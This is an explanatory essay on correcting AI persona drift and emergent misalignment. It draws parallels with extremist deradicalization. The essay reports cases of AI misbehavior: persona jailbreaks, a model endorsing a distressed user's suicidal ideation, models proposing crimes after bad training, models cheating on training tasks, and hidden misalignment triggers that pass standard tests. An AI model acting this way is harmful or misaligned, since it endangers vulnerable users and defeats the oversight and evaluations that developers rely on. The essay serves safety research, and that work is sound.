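Both kinds of help are tailored, but mentoring depends on trust that builds over time. The monitor's instruction disappeared after one reply, and the student model had no relationship with the monitor. The monitor could also read everything the student had just said, whereas a mentor sees only what a client chooses to show. Usman Khan had two mentors while he appeared to be doing well.

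A mentor in an exit program also helps somebody leave a role, whereas the monitor kept a model in one and often had to prompt it to show more of the symptoms it had stopped showing. This made the monitor more like a theater director giving notes to an actor. A monitor that guided a drifted assistant back to its default persona would be more like a mentor.

The placebo is the part of this research that would be most useful to evaluators of human programs. A mentor provides regular company as well as individual advice, and either might help. To separate their effects, a trial could give every participant the same number of hours with a mentor but base the conversations on an individual assessment for only half of them.

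Engineers could run the equivalent test on a default persona by replaying conversations in which an assistant has already drifted. At the same point in each conversation, they would insert a tailored instruction, a standard reminder, a placebo exchange or nothing. The final questions should cover behavior that neither the monitor nor the reminder had mentioned. If the tailored instruction still did best, it might justify running a second model. If the standard reminder did equally well, engineers could use a fixed exchange of 78 tokens instead, which would take much less compute.

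## Steering and capping activations

A reminder changes the text a model reads. Engineers can instead change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. To restore the default persona this way, they first need to know which activations go with it.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognizable traits.

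Lu and colleagues located the default persona by comparing it with 275 other characters. Each character had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per character. A judge model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that were. They did the same for the default persona, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, they then subtracted:

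Assistant Axis = average for the default persona − average of the role averages

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so subtracting their activations should cancel most of the subject matter and leave the difference between answering as the assistant and answering as someone else.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without specifying where the assistant was. This direction was close to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (1 would mean the same direction). Consultants and reviewers were at one end and ghosts and bards at the other, and the arrangement of roles was similar in all three models.

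The axis seems to exist partly before post-training creates the assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which had no post-training, toward the assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. The assistant probably inherited a good deal from helpful human characters in the pretraining text.

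### A constant push or a floor

Constant steering adds a fixed amount of the axis to the activations at every token. Lu and colleagues tried steering both toward the assistant and away from it. When they told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one. Steered away from the assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it answered as C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code.

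Steering activations toward the assistant persona reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply. The models seldom refused outright. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked, in the role of an eco-extremist, how to disrupt a business, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

The trouble with a constant push is that it also affects replies that need no correction, and Anthropic warns that this could make a model less capable. Activation capping corrects only activations that fall below a floor:

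h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation for one token at one layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along the axis. The floor is τ (tau), min picks the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, and the arrow means the result replaces h.

Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3, which is less than 0, so the rule subtracts −3v, which is the same as adding 3v. Because v has length one, this raises the projection by 3, to the floor. If the projection is 6, the difference is 1, so the min is 0 and nothing changes.

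A constant push of 3 would treat the first activation identically and the others differently:

| Projection before | After a constant push of 3 | After capping with a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | 8 |

Despite its name, this "cap" sets a minimum. Both methods move h only along v, so at that layer they leave the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged. That may be why a correction can change who seems to be speaking without garbling the answer.

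### Setting the floor

To choose a floor, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of the 912,000 answers they had collected and tested four percentiles. The 25th best balanced safety and capability. They say the average ordinary assistant reply lies at about the same point. By construction, ordinary replies lie closer to the assistant end than the average role does, so the researchers presumably counted the percentile from that end.

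A floor set at about the assistant's own average is fairly high. If ordinary replies scatter evenly around that average, up to half could fall below the floor and receive a small correction. Capping is gentler than constant steering, but it may act more often than Anthropic suggests when it says that capping leaves most behavior untouched.

Capping also had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect, possibly because later layers can recover the drifted persona from information that a correction at one layer leaves in place. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

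### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, and it cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Anthropic's article about the research puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent.

Both figures are relative reductions. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without a cap, so a 60 percent cut would still leave a success rate of about 26 to 35 percent, well above the rate for the same questions without an assigned character.

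The researchers looked for lost abilities with four tests:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following instructions;
- MMLU Pro, from which they took 1,400 questions on general knowledge;
- GSM8k, from which they took 1,000 math problems;
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence.

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's soft skills. With the best settings, performance held up on all four tests, and a few settings slightly improved some scores.

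These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers compared many settings on these tests and reported the best. The tests also consist largely of bounded tasks, which tend to keep a model near its default persona. They therefore show little about how capping affects fiction or writing in someone else's voice, where it would make the largest corrections.

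The case studies are closer to ordinary use. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." Its position on the axis slowly fell, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with the cap on. Llama still engaged, but it gently suggested connecting with other people and recognized the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress.

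Lu and colleagues do not claim the capped replies were the best possible. The replay also reused the user's original messages, so the user was responding to things the capped model had not said. A real user might have calmed down after a more cautious reply, or left for another chatbot.

### An English floor in other languages

Lu and colleagues built and calibrated the axis in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate axis in Qwen 3 32B for each of 31 languages, using translated prompts for 30 roles and 50 questions.

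Two independently built English axes had a cosine similarity of 0.969. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Noise explains little of the low Swahili figure, since two separately built Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886.

The floor also transferred badly to other languages. Yoo and colleagues measured the model's default state in each language along the English axis, in the same eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. All 30 languages other than English fell below the English floor, and those with less text on the web tended to be furthest below. A cap calibrated on English would therefore correct typical replies in those languages even when the model had not drifted. In the languages furthest below the floor, it would amount to constant steering, which capping was meant to avoid.

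Yoo and colleagues measured these positions without running the cap in other languages, so it is unclear whether the extra correction would make replies worse. A low reading is also ambiguous, because if a language's own axis points in a different direction, its default persona will score lower on the English axis even when the model is behaving as a normal assistant. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model may need less of a push to leave its default persona in such languages, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages with less training text.

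The steering experiment was more hopeful for the axis itself. It combined 315 harmful requests with a prompt to play an amoral chatbot, in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help 51 percent of the time. Steering strongly toward the assistant cut this to 23 percent. Where using a language's own axis instead of the English one made a clear difference, it changed the rate by only about two percentage points.

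The English floor does not seem to work in other languages, though the English direction works passably, so engineers who want to cap a multilingual model should at least set a separate floor for each language. A language model produced the translations and no native speaker checked them, which matters most for the languages with the largest gaps.

### A normal reading without a normal manner

Ding and colleagues tried steering to reverse the drift they had found in coding sessions. They measured how far Qwen 3 32B had moved along the axis that Lu and colleagues had released, relative to its position in a fresh chat. They then added back 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that distance at layer 32 for every token the model wrote.

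The reading on the axis recovered as the dose increased, but the judge's score for assistant-like manner fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3.

This was constant steering at one layer, so it doesn't show that capping eight later layers would fail. Stronger steering could also have lowered the scores by making the text less fluent, which the researchers did not check. But Lu and colleagues had reduced harmful answers by steering a single middle layer, so the number of layers may not fully explain the result.

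The two studies may have examined different kinds of drift. The Assistant Axis measures the contrast between an assistant and the average of many characters, including ghosts and demons. A model that names Python as its favorite language after a long coding session is chattier but still recognizably an assistant. That change may lie mostly along other directions, which pushing along this axis would not affect.

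Steering and capping also require access to activations while the model runs. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone with enough hardware has it for open models. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally doesn't, so it must rely on methods such as resets and reminders.

The evidence is limited even for developers. Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two fairly modest models, and there appears to be no published test on a frontier model or one that reasons at length before answering.

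### Vectors for single traits

The Assistant Axis treats the persona as a whole, whereas persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, isolate individual traits. The method compares a model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait with its activations when it is prompted to suppress that trait (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), among others. Adding a vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens it, so engineers could in principle make a model less sycophantic without pushing its whole persona toward the default.

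In practice, the traits are not fully separate, and their vectors tend to shift together when a model is trained further. The standard method also fails to find vectors for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector borrowed from a related model can recover a missing direction, so failure to find a vector does not show that the model lacks the trait.

Engineers can also apply persona vectors during training. In "preventative steering", they add the vector for an unwanted trait while training a model on data that displays that trait, then remove the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights should change less to produce it.

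Tang, Murillo and colleagues looked for side effects in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). Steering against hallucination affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 91 to 6 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B, while hallucination scores stayed at 70 percent or higher. Much of this improvement may have been repair of refusals that training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened.

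Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score on one test of harmful answers fell from 67 to 61 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on another rose from 42 to 59 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering grew stronger, so a developer who checked only capabilities would have missed these changes in safety.

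Each result came from a single run, and steering during training is a different intervention from capping. But Lu and colleagues tested their cap's safety mainly with one set of jailbreaks, so other safety tests might reveal side effects.

### Restoring the assistant or removing the villain

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, applied a related method to versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. Earlier work had studied features that became more active after this kind of training, several of which corresponded to misaligned personas. The new study examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most.

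The feature whose activation fell the most responds to explanatory, instructional writing on the web. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning it back up lowered both the misalignment and incoherence scores to below 1 percent in every misaligned model. No other feature the researchers tried worked as well.

Turning down the assistant features in the healthy model usually did little to make it malicious, whereas steering the misaligned persona features could push a model toward or away from misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned features drive the bad behavior and the assistant features protect against it. Criminologists draw a similar distinction between risk factors and protective factors, although OpenAI does not make that comparison.

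Steering is practical as a defense because engineers can strengthen the assistant without first working out which character has replaced it. Capping relies on the same idea. But OpenAI applied a constant push at every token, and its post reports no general capability tests. The push also left the weights unchanged, so the bad behavior would presumably return if the push were removed.

### When the cap comes off

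Nobody appears to have tested whether drift returns after engineers remove a cap mid-conversation, but two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin are relevant.

Both experiments used the conversation in which a user persuades Qwen that it is conscious. In one, the researchers capped the model's activations only while it wrote its replies. While it read the user's messages, its position on the axis was almost the same as in the uncapped conversation. They infer that the model does not hold its persona continuously, and that the axis represents the user during the user's turn.

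The other experiment tested what carries the persona from one reply to the next. During a conversation, the software usually stores some of the numbers computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Beckmann and Butlin left the text unchanged but shifted the stored numbers for the model's own past replies by about 15 percent along the axis. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a language model every time after it. On 12 other questions, its average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the persona that claims to be conscious).

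A model's persona seems to persist partly through the numbers stored in its key-value cache. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) found that a persona introduced by editing these numbers lasted for 150 tokens, though the check covered only three samples from one model.

If this is right, the effect of lifting a cap should depend on when it was applied. If it was applied late, drift would probably return once it was lifted, because the earlier drifted replies are still in the context. If the cap was on from the start, both the replies and the stored numbers would have been restrained, so there would be little drift to resume, though the next provocative message could still cause some.

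When a conversation moves to another server, the software often rebuilds the stored numbers by running the transcript through the model again. If the cap is off during this step, the rebuilt numbers will not include its corrections, even for replies the model wrote with the cap on. The restrained wording of those replies would remain, but it is unknown how much protection the wording alone would give.

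### Medication, supervision and restraint

None of these studies compares capping with a treatment for people, so any human counterpart has to be inferred from how the methods work.

Medication resembles steering because it acts on internal processes without persuasion, and its effect usually fades when treatment stops. A constant push is like a regular dose that a patient takes whether or not they have symptoms that day. But no drug targets an extremist outlook, whereas the axis was built to separate one persona from others. A patient can also notice and report side effects and often refuse the drug, while engineers have to look for a cap's side effects with tests that may miss them.

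Constant supervision is closer to the capping rule, since a supervisor watches all the time and steps in only when something goes wrong. But Usman Khan's supervisors relied on his outward compliance, and he knew they were watching, whereas a cap measures the model's internal state and corrects it before the next word appears. Nothing in these studies suggests that the models adapted to the cap, although a model might learn to get around it if developers trained it with the cap on.

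Like physical restraint, an activation cap needs no cooperation and stops working when someone removes it. But restraint stops an act without changing the intention behind it. A cap changes the computation that produces the reply, rather than holding back a finished harmful one. A filter that blocks harmful replies after the model has written them would be a closer match for restraint.

The closest mechanical match to activation capping may come from outside work on extremism: a pacemaker that sends a pulse only when the heart's own rate falls below a set minimum. The comparison is imperfect because a pacemaker corrects the heartbeat itself, while a cap corrects a reading used as a proxy for behavior. In the coding sessions, steering brought Qwen's reading back toward normal but did not do the same for its manner.

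## Retraining and relapse

Resets, reminders and caps don't change a model's weights, so they cannot undo drift caused by bad training. Retraining can, and it is the technical remedy closest to deradicalization because it aims to change the model's tendencies as well as its behavior. It can work very fast, but it can also leave some of the bad behavior in situations that standard tests don't cover.

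### How narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied drift of this kind. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then told it they needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After this training, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

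OpenAI's explanation is that some of the characters a model learns from its pretraining text are malicious. A malicious character would plausibly give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character is an easy way to make the bad answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. The misaligned persona features described earlier fit this account. The feature that most strongly steers GPT-4o's misbehavior responds to quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and similar figures.

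*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination. Bad training also weakened features tied to the assistant's identity, which fits OpenAI's finding that helpful-assistant features protect against misalignment.

The persona account is not settled. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations rest on different models and training data, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, but other teams have produced it in models with half a billion.

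### A quick repair

OpenAI further trained a version of GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned, a process the press called rehabilitation. After 30 steps, or 120 examples, the model's misalignment score had fallen to 0 percent.

The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is more cautious. It puts the score at 0.1 percent after 35 steps, because of a single ambiguous answer. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that related examples undo the original training, while unrelated examples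 mainly stop its effects from spreading. They claim only that this type of misalignment is easy to reverse.

Other researchers have also found that the subject of the good examples matters little. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) combined 12 kinds of bad training with 12 kinds of good training in each of three open models. Misalignment was low after most of the repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad.

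*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the repair is as quick as it looks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one base model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's data had a similar imbalance. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a repaired model can resist more bad data.

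A smaller study, *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations* by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, tested a more unusual remedy. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,752 answers containing dangerous medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers and made factual errors, such as attributing *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse. Next, they trained it on questions and answers based on six optimistic essays about AI, on the theory that a model might learn to be good by reading that AI will be good. Both the misaligned answers and the factual errors fell back to about their original levels.

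A reader objected that the study had no control using text unrelated to AI, so any further training might have made the model forget the bad advice. The factual errors support this objection to some extent, since essays about AI presumably contain little about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The finding that unrelated data usually works also supports it. The study is stronger evidence that this model was easy to repair than that optimism was the cause.

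### What standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether retraining removes the damage or hides it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples in which the assistant was helpful, harmless and honest. Then they asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They did this both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That prompt asks for nothing harmful but resembles the insecure-code training data.

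After retraining on 10,000 good examples, the model passed the standard test. The paper gives its rate of misaligned answers as 0 percent in one place and 0.1 percent in another. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41 percent, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o.

A rate of 0.41 percent is roughly 10 answers out of 2,400 across three training runs, which is easy to miss. A tester who happened to use the right prompt and collected 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times in three (0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66). The tester would need about 730 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of good examples.

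The hidden misalignment was far more common when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one training set. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the coding prompt 22.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix.

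In another mixture, 20 percent of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the question described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned.

Training on good examples seems to work better after training on bad ones than mixed with them. In the retraining experiment, the model trained on 6,000 insecure examples and then on 10,000 good ones. More than a third of the examples were bad, yet the final rate was 0.41 percent. The researchers did not design the experiments for this comparison, but the difference is very large. This is worrying because bad examples that slip into real training data usually arrive mixed with good ones.

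Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case from Anthropic. Models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks went through safety training on chats. They then behaved well in chat tests, but in some tests where they worked as agents, up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained.

### Two effects of bad training

To explain these results, Dubiński and colleagues divide the effect of bad training into two parts. Training on insecure code favors any change that makes the model more likely to write such code. One such change is a general shift in the model's character, which would show up in every kind of conversation. They call this unconditional misalignment. Another is a shift tied to features that the bad examples share, such as Python templates. This produces conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt has those features.

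Training on good chat examples counteracts the general shift, because a malicious character would answer ordinary questions badly. But these examples presumably contain few Python templates, so they do little to change the response tied to templates.

The misbehavior is broad even though the condition that triggers it is narrow. When the trigger is present, the model may lie, endorse extreme views or give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, but here the model learns the trigger by accident from its training data.

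OpenAI's comparison of secure code with health advice suggests that good examples might correct the conditional misbehavior if they resembled the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues retrained only on chats and general instructions, so they did not test this, though doing so would take little compute.

### Permission to misbehave

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the general shift in character. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that requests or permits the bad behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. If the prompt already includes "You are a malicious, evil assistant", insecure code is an unsurprising response, so training on it is less likely to change the model's character in general.

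Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers. With no system prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to eight test questions 0 percent of the time. With the training prompt, it did so 10.4 percent of the time. A harmless prompt with the opposite meaning, which asked for obvious answers, still produced 2.4 percent.

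Triggers can be even less predictable. Dubiński and colleagues also used a dataset with 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, among 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same distinctive answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers.

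The rate was close to 100 percent when the inoculation prompt was restored. It was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A second inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers, so the researchers treat these results as examples of what can happen.

In the Hitler experiment, the system prompt "Adopt a HHH LLM character" (HHH stands for helpful, harmless and honest) also made misaligned answers clearly more common. A reminder reinjected to restore the default persona could therefore trigger misaligned answers if it resembled a prompt from the bad training. Engineers who combine retraining with reminders should test the two together.

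### What reduced the hidden problem

Inoculation worked better when the researchers trained the model on bad answers it had produced itself under the inoculation prompt. Since the model already answered this way under that prompt, training had less to change. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated or resembled the inoculation prompt.

| Model and bad training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
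|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |

Qwen hardly benefited here, but it did benefit in a variant where the other model's answers were less like its own. Developers therefore can't count on the method, although it helps in some cases.

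Reasoning helped too. When DeepSeek trained on wrong answers together with the reasoning that led to them, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning explains the bad answer away, for instance by noting that the user wants a wrong one. But the rate also fell to 6.3 percent when they deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it. Most of the improvement therefore came without any reasoning text:

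(18.4 − 6.3) / (18.4 − 3.1) ≈ 0.79

The 18.4 percent came from an earlier experiment with differently filtered answers, which may account for some of the drop.

Anthropic has reported better results from production training, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering, both of which helped in the smaller experiments. The behavior was cheating on tasks to earn reward, which pretraining text may associate less strongly with evil than Nazism. When Anthropic instead rewrote finished attempts to include permission to cheat and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks.

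Anthropic also ran its tests without the inoculation prompt. The GPT-4.1 model trained on wrong trivia answers looked perfect when tested that way. The reduction of 75 to 90 percent is encouraging for ordinary use, but it can't show that production training avoids hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their experiments can't show whether it does either.

### Relapse without deceit

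The human behavior closest to conditional misalignment is relapse on returning to old surroundings, the kind of trigger that Simi and colleagues described in former white supremacists. A model that behaves well in chats but badly inside a Python template is similar in one respect: it seems recovered in some settings but not in others. Dubiński and colleagues do not make this comparison.

People can often recognize and avoid their triggers. A former extremist may know that a certain bar or song is dangerous. The model's triggers can be as arbitrary as a request to be funny, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model could warn anyone about them. A human relapse can also worsen as the person returns to old friends and loses new ones, but the model's bad behavior lasts as long as the trigger is in its context, and a new chat without the trigger starts normally.

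The results also resemble passing an assessment without lasting change. Usman Khan may have been deceiving his supervisors, which for a model would mean recognizing the test and holding back. But a model with a hidden trigger can pass without deceiving anyone, because the test lacks the cue and the good examples never changed how the model responds to it. The experiments show that bad behavior after a clean test is poor evidence of deception, though they don't rule it out.

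If a model were hiding its behavior, evaluators would need tests that it couldn't recognize as tests. If the tests merely lack the cue that triggers the behavior, evaluators need more varied tests, starting with the formats, topics and system prompts found in the suspect training data. Evaluators who don't know what that data contained are unlikely to guess the cues, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive search would be practical.

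When developers do know which data caused the damage, returning to an earlier copy of the model is simpler. This removes both kinds of misalignment, but also anything useful the model learned after that copy was saved.

### Preventing the damage

Repairing a drifted persona requires undoing changes that nobody may have fully identified. Prevention avoids this problem, but developers have to apply it before they know whether the data is harmful, so it must not make training on harmless data less effective.

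Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defenses with this in mind. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and checked whether each defense also interfered with harmless tasks. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on the bad legal advice. Without a defense, the rate was 25.3 percent.

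| Defense during training | Misaligned answers (%) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the original model's answers | 2.2 | Could not learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Adding an "evil" persona vector | 1.0 | Blocked learning in a reinforcement learning test |
| Inoculation prompt | 16.5 | Weak protection in this model |
| Mixing in random good examples | 2.3 | Answers became less coherent as examples were added |
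| Mixing in selected good examples | 0.8 | Answers less coherent than with the persona vector |

Across all four datasets, the persona vector cut misalignment by an average of 96.6 percent, and the selected examples cut it by 94.3 percent. But the vector seriously impaired learning in the reinforcement learning test. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on math problems from 66 to 91 percent, while training with the vector at the strength used in the main tests lowered it to 38 percent.

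Kaczér and colleagues selected good examples by looking for answers to which a healthy model assigns a high probability and misaligned models a low one. Adding just 5 percent more data this way was enough, and they consider it the best method overall. But it still mixes good data with bad, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that mixing can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. The main test used the same 24 questions for every dataset, so it was not designed to find triggers specific to one of them.

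Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, work on the model's internal features instead. They compared a healthy Llama 3.1 8B with a misaligned copy and picked 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the healthy model and reduce it in the damaged one. During training, they penalized changes in these features in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

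penalty = max(0, activity in the model being trained − activity in the original model)²

If the feature's activity is 2 in the original model, the penalty is 9 when training raises it to 5 and zero when training lowers it to 1. Like an activation cap, the penalty only limits increases, but it shapes the weights during training, so nothing extra has to run with the model afterwards.

The task was hard because the model had to learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming bad in general. Averaged over six fields, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4 percent. This was a better trade-off than inoculation, steering or a penalty for departing from the original model offered. The comparison did not include Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples.

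Misalignment gradually returned when training continued over the same data for more rounds, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features that could steer the misaligned behavior, and blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. Their best explanation is that the model learned other ways to produce the same behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a hard projection, which is stricter than a penalty, still worked after a second round.

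Stopping training earlier is a simpler precaution. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping before that point avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90 percent of the task performance.

Developers can also watch for warning signs inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the feature linked to villains became clearly more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment when 5 percent of the training data was insecure code. The feature may have been an early sign of behavior that the standard questions could not bring out, but neither study tested this.

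## Returning to the same group

The remedies so far treat one agent or one person at a time. But many agents work in groups, and an agent may have drifted because of what the others wrote. If engineers restore it and send it back, it will read messages from the same agents. Former extremists have a similar problem when their friends are still in the movement. No published experiment appears to have returned a restored agent to a drifted group, so we have to infer the likely result from research on people and experiments on how agents influence one another.

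### The pull of old ties

*Returning to the Fight* found a link between old ties and relapse. Vande Velde and Mine report that this link is fairly consistent across earlier research, but their own Belgian data can't test it because criminal records don't show whom people stay in touch with.

Social ties also affect whether people leave at all. According to CREST's *Countering Violent Extremism Interventions*, members without supportive friends or relatives outside the movement are less likely to leave, even if they are disillusioned. CREST's *A Systematic Review of Post-2017 Research on Disengagement and Deradicalisation* found that relatives and friends are sometimes the most successful at helping someone leave, because they can challenge and support the person at the same time.

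In the research covered by the same review, prison often helped people leave extremist groups, partly by separating them from other members. The review therefore disputes the common view that prison mainly breeds extremists. The benefit of separation may end when people are released. Threats from former comrades can also keep members from leaving or force those who have left to return.

Most of this research had no comparison group, so the direction of cause is uncertain. People may keep seeing old comrades because they never lost their commitment. *Returning to the Fight* took beliefs into account, but only as people described them in their memoirs. Researchers could settle the question for agents by randomly assigning each restored agent to interact with either drifted or undrifted agents.

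### When the whole group stops

Old friends are less of a danger if they give up violence too. *Returning to the Fight* found that people went back to terrorism about as often as ordinary criminals reoffend, except when a whole group had chosen to disarm. The Northern Irish prisoners who rarely reoffended after their early release also had ties to groups on ceasefire.

Egypt's Islamic Group is a well-known example. Its leaders toured the prisons to win over their followers. On July 5, 1997, six of its imprisoned leaders signed a statement renouncing all violence, and a member announced it during his trial in a military court, according to First Things' *Can Muslims Reject Violence* (2015). By 2002, this ceasefire had grown into comprehensive deradicalization, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The leaders also published books on their new position. The newspaper Dawn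 quotes their warning that no one in their ranks should think about "restarting the wheel of violence again".

Not every member followed the leaders' decision at once. Some had pledged to fight on, and four months after the statement, a faction that regarded it as an unacceptable compromise organized the murder of 58 tourists.

The government also helped the leaders. Its officials were skeptical at first but later encouraged the process, according to the Washington Institute. By 2008, an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 jihadist prisoners in Egypt had repented, about 12,000 of them from the Islamic Group. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) notes that some groups questioned their sincerity.

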